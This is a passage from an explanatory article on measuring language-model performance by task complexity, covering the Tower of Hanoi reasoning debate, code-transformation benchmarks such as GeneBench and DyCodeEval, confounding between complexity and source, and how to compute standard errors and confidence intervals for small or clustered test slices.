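Several of the same researchers at Apple then looked for a feature they could increase gradually. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the number of pieces grows. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, taking actors and their agents across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

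The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts per puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They compared *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with standard versions of the same models. On small puzzles, the standard versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero.

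Shojaee and colleagues were surprised to find that reasoning models used fewer thinking tokens as puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty left. They were also surprised that giving the models the solution algorithm to follow barely changed the size at which they failed. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills and might face a fundamental limit.

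#### Lawsen's objections and the replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment.

The most damaging objection was that the original study counted models as failing when they did not solve versions of the river puzzle that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticizes the study for including unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these versions. They reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the collapse on this puzzle does not depend on the impossible cases.

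Lawsen also argued that models stopped early because the answers were too long. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid an overly long answer. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, so a 13-disk solution exceeds a 64,000-token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) assumes much faster growth because it counts the full list of moves again at every step. Lawsen made the same assumption in an earlier version but dropped it after readers pointed out that models don't work that way.

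The token limit cannot explain the main result, because models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen now thinks the models stopped on their own. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made illegal moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255, whereas a model that merely stopped writing would have left a correct but unfinished list.

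A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% |

The score collapses although the model is no worse at any single move. Shojaee and colleagues tested the related idea that random word choice causes the collapse. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, its score collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Random word choice therefore wasn't the cause, but a model can make occasional errors without it. Two other results are harder to explain by a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, and models failed on the much shorter river and checkers puzzles.

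Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. The models were very accurate, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. Both points are reasonable, because the two tests measure different abilities. Lawsen's test shows that the models can produce the method, which is enough for a user who can run the program. The original test shows that they could not reliably carry out the method by hand over hundreds of moves.

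The evidence supports the conclusion that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long sequences of exact steps and at some short puzzles, but it does not establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the experiment to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The puzzle sizes at which the 2025 models failed are not a guide to what current models can do.

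### Controlled changes to programs

Programs suit this method well, because a tester can change how a program is written and run it to check that it still does the same thing.

#### Adding complexity: GeneBench

*Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents GeneBench, a tool that makes existing Python test programs more complex without changing their results. It can make 22 kinds of edit, such as adding a nested loop, moving code into another file or running part of it in a separate thread. The tool applies edits in many combinations, discards versions that fail the original tests or become too hard to read, and keeps editing the most complex remaining versions for up to an hour.

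The researchers transformed 714 programs and tested 13 models on predicting inputs and outputs, repairing bugs and translating code from Python to Java. They report an average drop of 35.2%, ranging from 14.9% for predicting inputs to 60.5% for translation. These are relative drops averaged over the models, so weak models have a large influence. For example, CodeLlama 13B fell from 4.8% to 0.8% on translation, a relative drop of 83%. The average translation score fell by about 22 percentage points, from 43.5% to 21.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, dropped by only 7.3% on average.

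Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand also claim that GeneBench can substitute for real-world tests. They compared its bug repair scores with those on 94 real bugs from SWE-bench. On average, the models repaired 32.1% of the bugs in one test set before transformation, 20.6% after it, and 17.6% of the real bugs. But the results for individual models differed much more between the transformed and real bugs. GPT-4o repaired 21% of the transformed programs and 47.9% of the real bugs, while DeepSeek-Coder 33B repaired 38% and 10.6%, so choosing between these two by GeneBench score would have meant picking the worse model for the real bugs.

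#### Changing the rules of the language

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the formal rules of a small language based on C and asked for the final value of every variable in a program. One altered version of the language swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. Another replaced the usual symbols with rare letters from the Caucasian Albanian script. A model that follows the supplied rules should handle both versions.

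The study used 162 programs adapted by hand from human solutions, 165 translated by a language model and 165 produced by a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates programs automatically. The groups' median cyclomatic complexity was 3, 9 and 100, respectively. The table shows the scores of two of the strongest of the 11 models under one of the study's two rule systems.

| Model and programs | Normal symbols | Traded meanings | New symbols |
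|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, human-written | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, machine-generated | 69% | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini, human-written | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini, translated | 96% | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini, machine-generated | 51% | 14% | 23% |

Most models did worse when symbols traded meanings than when the symbols were new. On human-written programs, the score of Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason step by step, fell from 75% to 3% with traded meanings, but only to 56% with new symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues concluded that models often rely on a symbol's usual meaning, even when given a different one. They had first checked that the models could match rules to plain descriptions, and most did so almost perfectly, so trouble reading the notation is unlikely to explain the drop.

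The comparison across a row is well controlled because the underlying programs are the same, but the groups of programs differ from each other in several ways. The machine-generated programs have a median of 794 lines, against 19 for the human-written ones, and their data flow is far more complex. Any of these differences could explain their lower scores.

#### New settings for old problems: DyCodeEval

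Programming problems that have been public for years may be in a model's training data. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) counters this by changing the story around a problem but keeping the task, so the original tests still apply. For example, a request to split a string into words becomes a request to find keywords in users' posts for a recommendation system. A language model proposes settings, gives each input a meaning in the chosen setting and rewrites the problem, then checks that the old solution still fits.

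To see whether this works, the researchers deliberately trained small models on the test problems. The table shows pass@3 on the original problems, and pass@3 when the model writes each of its three programs for a different rewritten version of the problem.

| Model | Original problem | Rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| The same model after training on the test | 82% | 13% |
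| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| The same model after training on the test | 88% | 24% |

Training on the answers nearly quadrupled the 1B model's score on the original problems and slightly lowered it on the rewritten ones, so rewriting the problems exposes this kind of memorization.

A small drop is harder to interpret. Models that the researchers had not trained on the test also scored lower on rewritten problems, by 11 points for CodeLlama 13B. Their existing training data may have included the originals, or the new versions may be harder. Chen, Pusarla and Ray acknowledge that some rewritten problems contain too much information and could confuse a reader. About 5% of the problems they checked did not match the original task, and this rose to 17% when a cheaper model did the rewriting.

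### Control and realism

Supporters of tests based on collected items object that built items can be unlike anything a user would write. For example, GeneBench turned a short function that edits text into one that also runs a statistical test on six fixed numbers and ignores the result, a step any programmer would delete. A model that fails because of this step may be failing for the same reason as the models that subtracted the small kiwis, which has little to do with how complex real programs are.

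Changing exactly one feature is also difficult. The transformed programs in GeneBench are longer as well as more complex, and in one test set the average length rose from 49 tokens to 304. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand point out that this is far below the length the models can read, but the extra length can still make a text harder to follow. In the river puzzle, the boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs and three people when there are more, so the rules change along with the size of the group.

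Some failures appear only when several features change together. When Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand made one edit per program instead of the usual ten or so, the models' results hardly changed. A tester who tried each edit separately would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Supporters of controlled changes reply that a tester can often measure an unwanted side effect. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' study, the rare letters roughly doubled the number of tokens in the machine-generated programs, while swapping the meanings of familiar symbols added no tokens. Swapping meanings still caused the larger drop, so length cannot explain it. A tester can check for combined effects by changing two features separately and then together, although the number of versions grows quickly as features are added. The opposite edit, rewriting code to make it less complex, provides another check.

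Constructed test items can also stay close to real use. CheckList's invariance tests start from real tweets and change a word or two. Even swapped symbols resemble something in ordinary programming, since languages such as Python and C++ let programmers give "+" a new meaning.

Controlled changes still can't show how often a weakness will matter. For that, a tester needs a collection of real tasks with labels. For example, Thimmaiah and colleagues' results show that a model may misread a redefined "+", but a programmer has to look at real code to find out whether anyone redefines it.

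## Does complexity itself cause the failures?

Scores fell as complexity rose in ScenEval, in the study of 300 Python functions and in the built puzzles. Complexity itself may not be the cause, because complex programs also tend to be longer than simple ones, to come from different sources and to have more tests. Any of these differences could lower a score.

If complexity causes the failures, a programmer can help by splitting a complicated function into simpler ones before giving it to the model. Splitting won't help if the model fails on complicated functions only because they tend to use unfamiliar libraries, but the programmer could still use a complexity label to decide which answers to check.

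### How confounding creates a false effect

Confounding happens when two attributes occur together, so that a tester mistakes the effect of one for the effect of the other. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, whatever the topic. In the test set, 80% of the recursion tasks (which need a function that calls itself) are hard, but only 20% of the string tasks are. The topic scores are:

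recursion = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%

strings = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%

The profile shows a 24-point gap between the topics, although topic has no effect. A developer who trained the model on more recursion tasks would be addressing the wrong problem. Scoring easy and hard tasks separately removes the gap, because the model scores 90% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones in both topics.

An effect of topic can also look like an effect of complexity. Suppose instead that the model solves 58% of recursion tasks and 82% of string tasks, however complex they are. If recursion makes up 80% of the complex tasks and 20% of the simple ones, the model will score 63% on complex tasks and 77% on simple ones. Collecting more tasks in the same proportions would not correct this, and would make the tester more confident in the false conclusion that complexity caused the difference.

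### Comparing functions from the same source

In their study of 300 functions, Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues took all the low-complexity functions from three collections (HumanEval, MBPP and CRUXEval) and all the high-complexity ones from two others (LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard). Both models scored lower on the last two collections, so the fall in scores from low to high complexity could reflect complexity, source or both.

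Every source contributed functions to the medium-complexity band, so that band can help separate the effect of complexity from the effect of source. The published results give totals for each band and each source but not for each combination, which can be calculated by subtraction. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answered correctly on 180 functions from the three easier sources. Of these, 101 were low-complexity, so the other 79 must have been medium. It answered correctly on 55 functions from the harder sources, of which 38 were high-complexity and the remaining 17 medium.

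| | Easier sources, low | Easier sources, medium | Harder sources, medium | Harder sources, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 101 of 108 (94%) | 79 of 98 (81%) | 17 of 22 (77%) | 38 of 72 (53%) |
| CodeLlama | 94 of 108 (87%) | 72 of 98 (73%) | 11 of 22 (50%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |

From left to right, complexity changes first, then source, then complexity again. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 loses 40.7 points, of which 37.4 come from the two changes in complexity and 3.3 from the change of source. CodeLlama loses almost as much, 39.8 points, but only 16.3 come from complexity and 23.5 from source. The main factor therefore appears to differ between the two models, even though both were given the same functions.

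This contrast depends on only 22 functions, too few to be conclusive for either model. The 95% confidence intervals for the scores on these functions are 57% to 90% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 31% to 69% for CodeLlama. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 24-point drop from medium to high complexity and CodeLlama's 23-point drop between sources are each only about twice their standard error.

The evidence is stronger for the drop from low to medium complexity on the three easier sources. Across 206 functions, scores fell by about 13 points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 14 for CodeLlama. Differences between the sources are unlikely to explain the drop, because each model scored similarly on all three (between 85% and 89% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2).

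There is also clear evidence that complexity does not fully explain the failures. Both models scored lower on BigCodeBench-Hard than on LeetCode, even though high-complexity functions make up 71% of the BigCodeBench-Hard items and 80% of the LeetCode items. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 47% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 65% on LeetCode, and CodeLlama scored 38% and 53%. BigCodeBench emphasizes calls to library functions, which may be hard for a reason that cyclomatic complexity does not measure.

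Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues also asked questions in words about 60 of the functions, such as what a variable was for or what would happen in an unusual case. From low to high complexity, scores fell from 100% to 75% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 90% to 60% for CodeLlama. These drops are smaller than the drop of about 40 points on exact outputs, where one slip in following the program makes the answer wrong. The pattern is therefore not limited to exact outputs, but these results have the same confounding.

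To compare low and high complexity within one source, a tester would have to find or write complicated functions in the style of the easier collections and simple ones in the style of the harder collections.

### Adding the other attributes to a regression

Matching works well for one or two attributes. With more, most cells contain too few items to compare, and testers turn to *regression*, which fits an equation with a separate term for each attribute. For the first invented case above, the equation would be:

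score = 90 − 40 × (1 if hard) − 0 × (1 if recursion)

Each number is the estimated effect of one attribute when the others stay the same. The method can use all the items at once, but it relies on the equation having the right form and including the attributes that matter.

Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues fitted a regression with four measures of complexity: cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth, the number of branching points, and Halstead volume, which reflects how many symbols a program uses and how varied they are. All four had a statistically significant link with wrong answers. But the regression did not include source as a variable, so it cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effect of source any better than the raw scores can.

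Its individual numbers are also hard to interpret, because one change to the code can affect several measures at once. The researchers report the numbers as *odds ratios*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, each extra point of cyclomatic complexity multiplied the odds by 0.66, which would reduce odds of 4 to 2.64, or a 73% chance. But an extra `if` adds both a point of cyclomatic complexity and a branching point, which has its own odds ratio of 0.68. Together they would reduce the chance to 64%, before any change in nesting or Halstead volume. The researchers do not claim that any one measure matters more than the others.

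Thimmaiah and colleagues ran a separate regression for each of their three groups of programs, which keeps the source constant. Failure was most strongly linked to the nesting depth of loops and conditions in the human-written programs, but size and *data flow* (how values pass from one variable to another) mattered more in the translated and machine-generated ones. The results support a real link between complexity and failure within a source. They also suggest that testers should not rely on cyclomatic complexity alone, because it increases by the same amount whether two `if` statements are nested or in a row, and it does not measure data flow.

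Other studies report the pattern without such controls. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to turn 400 Python programs into TLA+, a language for describing a program's possible states so that a checker can examine them all. Success fell as cyclomatic complexity, loop depth and the number of variables rose. The programs came from three collections, including 262 from MBPP and 33 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The contest programs were probably more complex, so source could again explain part of the drop.

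### Controlling for code length

Length is an obvious suspect because each extra decision adds code. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, tried to remove its influence with *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities follow each other after allowing for a third:

partial correlation = (r_cs − r_cl × r_ls) ÷ √((1 − r_cl²) × (1 − r_ls²))

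Here r_cs is the correlation between complexity and score, r_cl the correlation between complexity and length, and r_ls the correlation between length and score. Suppose they are −0.6, 0.8 and −0.75. The numerator is then −0.6 − (0.8 × −0.75) = 0, so complexity does not help predict score once length is known. If r_cs were −0.8 instead, the partial correlation would be about −0.5, and complexity would still be related to score after controlling for length.

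In *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, Xie and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on three tasks: repairing 271 programs, translating 535 programs from Python to C, and predicting the output of 162 programs. For each complexity measure, they sorted the programs into about ten equal groups and correlated each group's median complexity with its average score. They concluded that traditional measures have no consistent link with performance once length is taken into account. The abstract of the version accepted at ICML, a machine learning conference, keeps the claim that the link is not consistent.

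The results in the first version do not fully support this conclusion. The table shows the statistically significant correlations for two of the four traditional measures. Halstead difficulty, like Halstead volume, comes from counting a program's symbols.

| | Repair | Translation | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | none | none | −0.78 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, controlling for length | none | −0.73 | −0.67 |
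| Halstead difficulty | −0.97 | −0.90 | none |
| Halstead difficulty, controlling for length | −0.93 | −0.70 | none |

With length controlled for, cyclomatic complexity correlates significantly with failure in two of the three tasks, up from one. Across all four measures, the number of significant correlations rises from four to five. The table in Xie and colleagues' paper does not show the "systematic disappearance of correlations under length control" that they describe.

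The grouping also makes the figures difficult to interpret. With ten groups, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.65 to count as significant, so a moderate link could appear as "none" in the table. The significant figures, however, are probably too large, because Xie and colleagues repeated each analysis with nine, ten and eleven groups and reported the strongest significant result. A strong correlation between groups also doesn't mean a large effect. If scores fell by one point from each group to the next, from 80% to 71%, the correlation would be −1, but knowing a program's complexity would do little to help predict whether the model would succeed on it.

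The study gives testers a reason not to expect the same complexity measure to work for every task, but it does not show that complexity has no effect. Controlling for length leaves only the difference between complex and simple programs of the same length. Adding decisions to a program normally makes it longer, and if that extra length is part of what makes complex programs hard, the control removes a real part of the effect.

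#### A measure built from the model's own uncertainty

Xie and colleagues propose a replacement called LM-CC, which they calculate as follows:

1. A language model, CodeLlama 7B, reads the program, and at each point the researchers measure how uncertain it is about what comes next.
2. They cut the program into pieces where the uncertainty is high and at structural boundaries, such as the end of a loop.
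3. They arrange the pieces in a hierarchy, with nested pieces below the ones that contain them.
4. They add up 0.8 × (number of pieces directly below) + 0.2 × (level in the hierarchy) over all the pieces.

Suppose a program has one top piece, two pieces below it, and two more below one of those. Counting the pieces directly below each piece gives 2 + 2 = 4, and adding the levels of all five pieces gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 11. LM-CC is therefore 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 11 = 5.4.

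The part of the LM-CC formula with the larger weight equals the number of pieces minus one, because every piece except the top one is directly below exactly one other piece. The code is cut where CodeLlama's predictions are uncertain, so LM-CC depends heavily on how much of the code is hard for a language model to predict. A high value could therefore mean that a program is unusual rather than structurally complicated.

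After controlling for length, LM-CC's correlations with performance were −0.93 for repair, −0.97 for translation and −0.92 for output prediction. The researchers picked two of six candidate features after looking at their correlations with performance on these three tasks, and chose the weight of 0.8 because it worked well on the same tasks. These figures are therefore not an independent test. A fair test would apply the finished formula to new tasks and other models.

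Xie and colleagues also tested whether lowering LM-CC improves results. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite the programs and kept the rewrites that lowered LM-CC without changing cyclomatic complexity. Scores rose from 13.4% to 16.2% on 58 repair tasks, from 42.2% to 46.5% on 99 translation tasks and from 97.8% to 98.3% on 60 output prediction tasks. These gains are equivalent to fewer than two extra programs for repair, about four for translation and less than one for output prediction.

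The rewriting experiment doesn't isolate the effect of LM-CC, because the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to make the code easier to read and understand. Clearer variable names could have helped as much as a change in structure. For the repair task, the researchers checked only that each rewritten program still failed its tests, so a rewrite that removed one of two bugs would have passed the check and made the task easier. Cyclomatic complexity stayed the same, so the experiment does suggest that something else affects the score.

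### Predicting success from code measurements

Mächtle and colleagues asked how well measurements of a program predict whether a model will understand it. They showed models Python programs from CodeNet, a large collection from online programming sites, each with an input and a possible output. The model had to decide whether the output was correct. Half of the outputs were correct, and the rest were ones the same program had produced for a different input.

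The researchers then trained two kinds of predictor for each model. One used about 300 measurements, including cyclomatic complexity, length and the number of loops. The other was UniXcoder, a small language model for code, which read the program, input and output directly. The first kind reached an average AUROC of 0.63 and UniXcoder reached 0.86, where guessing scores 0.5. Mächtle and colleagues concluded that traditional measures mostly don't capture the reasons models succeed and fail.

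The design of the task may also explain the failures. The published accuracy of 73.8% for Llama 3.3 70B fits its other results only if the precision and recall columns were swapped. With the columns corrected, Llama accepted 51% of the correct outputs and rejected 96% of the incorrect ones, so its success depended heavily on whether the output was correct. A predictor that used only the output's correctness would have an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama, compared with 0.63 for code measurements.

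No measure of complexity can show whether an output is correct, because the same program appears with both correct and incorrect outputs. UniXcoder can provide some of that information, since it was right 81.5% of the time when the researchers trained it to do the original task. Much of its lead as a predictor may come from detecting whether the output is correct, rather than from patterns in what is difficult for models. Comparing the predictors on correct outputs alone would better test whether complexity matters.

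The way the researchers split the data may also favor UniXcoder. They set aside 20% of the items to test the predictors, but do not say whether they kept all the items from the same programming problem in the same part. If the same program appeared in both parts with different inputs, UniXcoder could have memorized which programs a model tends to get wrong.

Even the AUROC of 0.63 for the code measurements may be too high. It comes from about 17 of the 300 measurements per model, which the researchers selected for their usefulness on held-out items. They appear to have used the same items for the final score. With all 300 measurements, the AUROC was only 0.55.

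For comparison, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's success in the study of 300 functions was −0.41, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. Confounding may explain part of the difference, because complexity in that study was also a good predictor of whether a function came from an easy or a hard source, while all of Mächtle and colleagues' programs came from one collection. The tasks differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

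### Whose program counts?

So far, complexity has meant the complexity of the program the model reads. When a model writes code, a tester has to choose whether to measure the complexity of the reference solution or of the model's own program.

Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, gave 85 C# tasks to GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3, and measured the complexity of the resulting programs. Complexity had almost no correlation with correctness (between −0.18 and 0.18). However, the models' average scores were between 96% and 99%, and only 16 of the 340 programs failed, so the study could hardly have found a strong correlation.

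The paper also found that when one model wrote a complex program for a task, the others usually did too, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.69, so complexity depends partly on the task. It also depends on the model. On the same tasks, GPT-4's programs had an average cyclomatic complexity of 5.16, while Claude's averaged 2.47.

To find out whether complex tasks cause failures, testers should sort tasks by the complexity of the reference solution rather than that of the model's own program. The reference solution exists before the model answers, whereas the complexity of the model's program is partly a result of what the model did. If wrong programs are simpler because they leave something out, as ScenEval's results suggest, sorting by the model's program could make simple code look riskier than complex code.

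### How extra tests can lower the score

Marking can also produce a drop that looks like an effect of complexity. A program counts as correct only if it passes all its tests, so it has more chances to fail when there are more tests. Suppose a generated program has a 98% chance of passing each test, independently of the others:

| Number of tests | Chance of passing them all |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98⁵ = 90% |
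| 10 | 0.98¹⁰ = 82% |
| 20 | 0.98²⁰ = 67% |

If simple tasks have five tests and complex ones have 20, the score is 23 points lower on the complex tasks, even though the programs are equally reliable on any single test. This difference in test counts is plausible because testers often write more tests for complex code. IBM explains that cyclomatic complexity gives the minimum number of tests needed to run each independent path.

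The effect cannot explain the results of Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues, who asked for one output per function. It could affect ScenEval, because EvoSuite usually generates more tests for code with more branches.

ScenEval's published scores suggest that complexity itself has only a small effect. On textbook tasks, about a quarter of ChatGPT's programs failed, and giving them partial credit for the tests they passed added only about seven points to the score, so they must have passed only about 28% of their tests on average. On Stack Overflow tasks, the figure is about 22%. The failing programs usually failed many of their tests, whereas small independent risks would have caused most of them to fail just one or two out of 20.

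On textbook tasks, up to about 7% of all programs could still be near misses, which failed despite passing 95% or more of their tests. If most of these were complex programs, they would make the drop in the complex bands look steeper. Paul and colleagues could check this by comparing the average share of tests passed in each complexity band, since that figure doesn't automatically fall when a program has more tests. They could also mark every program on the same number of randomly chosen tests.

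### Making the same program more complex

The most direct evidence comes from rewriting a program to be more complex without changing what it does. This rules out source and topic as explanations, because both versions have the same origin and purpose. The same tests can also be used for both.

In the GeneBench study, Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand found the effect varied greatly between models. In predicting the output of short Python programs, CodeLlama 13B's accuracy fell from 32% to 20% after the rewriting, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.5% to 84.5%. The reasoning model o4-mini's fell only from 99% to 96%, even though the rewritten programs were also much longer. Complexity and length together had little effect on a strong model when the programs were short.

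The rewritten programs are also unusual, which could explain part of the drop for weaker models. The researchers trained two of these models, CodeLlama 13B Instruct and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 106,000 other examples of rewritten code. Their average relative drop was about 42% before training and 17% after. This suggests that much of the original drop came from unfamiliar kinds of code.

Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand argue that unfamiliarity is not the main cause. They measured how much the rewriting changed the models' internal representation of each program. The change was much larger for programs from CRUXEval than for those from ClassEval, a set of longer programs, yet scores fell less on CRUXEval. But the models predicted inputs and outputs on CRUXEval and repaired bugs on ClassEval, so the comparison can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of the type of task.

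In their TLA+ study, Chen, Cao and colleagues rewrote programs differently, turning each one into a single loop that moves between numbered steps. This removes nested loops but makes the program longer. Averaged over the eight models, the share of programs for which at least one of three attempts produced a description that ran without errors fell from 41% to 38%. But among the descriptions that ran, average similarity to the correct ones rose from 34% to 54%. Removing the nested loops seems to have helped the models follow the code, though the extra length may have caused new mistakes.

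Together, these experiments make it likely that complicated code is harder for many models to process, but they do not separate the effect of extra decisions from the effects of length and unfamiliarity. A tester could separate the effects of decisions and length by writing three versions of each program that return the same results. For `first_negative`, these would be the original, a version with ten extra lines of plain arithmetic, and a version with ten extra lines containing several decisions. If scores fell equally on both longer versions, length would be the likely cause. If they fell further on the version with extra decisions, complexity would have an effect of its own.

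## Is a low slice score a real weakness or an error of measurement?

Looking for the cause of a low slice score makes sense only if the system really is worse on that kind of item. The score may also be low because the system missed a few items by chance, because some of the stored answers are wrong, or because the items don't have the attribute they are labeled with.

### How many items a slice needs

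The items in a slice are a sample of all the items the tester could have collected, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of these differences:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of items the system gets right and n is the number of items. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, a distance known as the margin of error. Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed for a chosen margin:

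n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

For a score of 75% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 288.

| Items in the slice | Standard error at 75% | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 26.8 points |
| 50 | 6.1 points | 12.0 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 8.5 points |
| 288 | 2.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,152 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

Halving the margin requires four times as many items. A tester who wanted a 5-point margin in each of 300 combinations of source, topic and complexity band would need 86,400 items, nearly seven times as many as ScenEval contains. Comparing two slices requires even more items per slice, because both scores are uncertain. With 288 items in each slice, the margin for the difference is about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 points requires 576 items in each slice.

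Running the system several times on the same items makes a slice score more precise, but only up to a limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, distinguishes error due to the choice of items from error due to the model's random variation. In his example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. Two answers per item reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. Even unlimited repeats would reduce it by only two-thirds, so 50 items with unlimited repeats would give about the same precision as 150 items answered once.

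The right margin also depends on what the tester wants to know. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can remove almost all uncertainty about accuracy on the exact questions. But a slice is supposed to represent a scenario, so its users normally need accuracy on the wider population, and the margins in the table apply.

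### Very small slices

The formula is unreliable for very small slices. If a system gets all ten items right, the standard error is zero, even though ten items can't prove that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, on 80,000 simulated test results with known true scores. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

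Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and never shrinks to zero width, or a Bayesian interval based on the initial assumption that every true score is equally likely. For ten correct answers out of ten, both run from about 72% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also warn testers not to rely on the size of the whole test when they report on its parts. For example, FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, but some categories have fewer than three problems.

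*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned test of translation between English and two languages of Namibia and Angola, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. Labels on its 600 items mark 11 features that often cause trouble, such as negation. The official ranking will use 180 items that developers promise not to study, which leaves about nine per feature. Küpers plans to handle these small slices by ranking systems only on all 180 items and publishing the feature scores with confidence intervals and a warning about slice size.

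Even so, Küpers calls nine items a "working minimum" for comparing slices, which seems low. He expects that with 180 items, differences below about 3 points on the translation score will be indistinguishable in many cases. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, that threshold rises to about 13 points with nine items (3 × √(180 ÷ 9)). Using the full 600 items gives at least 30 per feature and lowers the threshold to about 7 points.

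### Items that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that each item provides separate evidence. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about the same material. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of its questions. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which adds a term for related items:

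clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of (score of item i − average) × (score of item j − average)

The sum covers every pair of different items in the same group, in both orders. When a model tends to get related items right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, the clustered standard error for one Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by just 10%.

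Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026), in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, deal with the problem by resampling whole groups of questions. Their test measures how well AI agents use PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The test's 200 questions come from only 21 scenarios. They draw 21 scenarios at random, allowing repeats, and average the scores of those drawn. After many draws, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. GPT-5.4 averaged 73.6%, with an interval from 64.0% to 82.8%. This is about 19 points wide, compared with about 12 if all 200 answers were treated as independent.

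A drawback of averaging by scenario is that a scenario with one question counts as much as a scenario with 19. GPT-5.2 got the only question in one scenario wrong. Without that question, its average would have been 53.6% instead of 51.0%.

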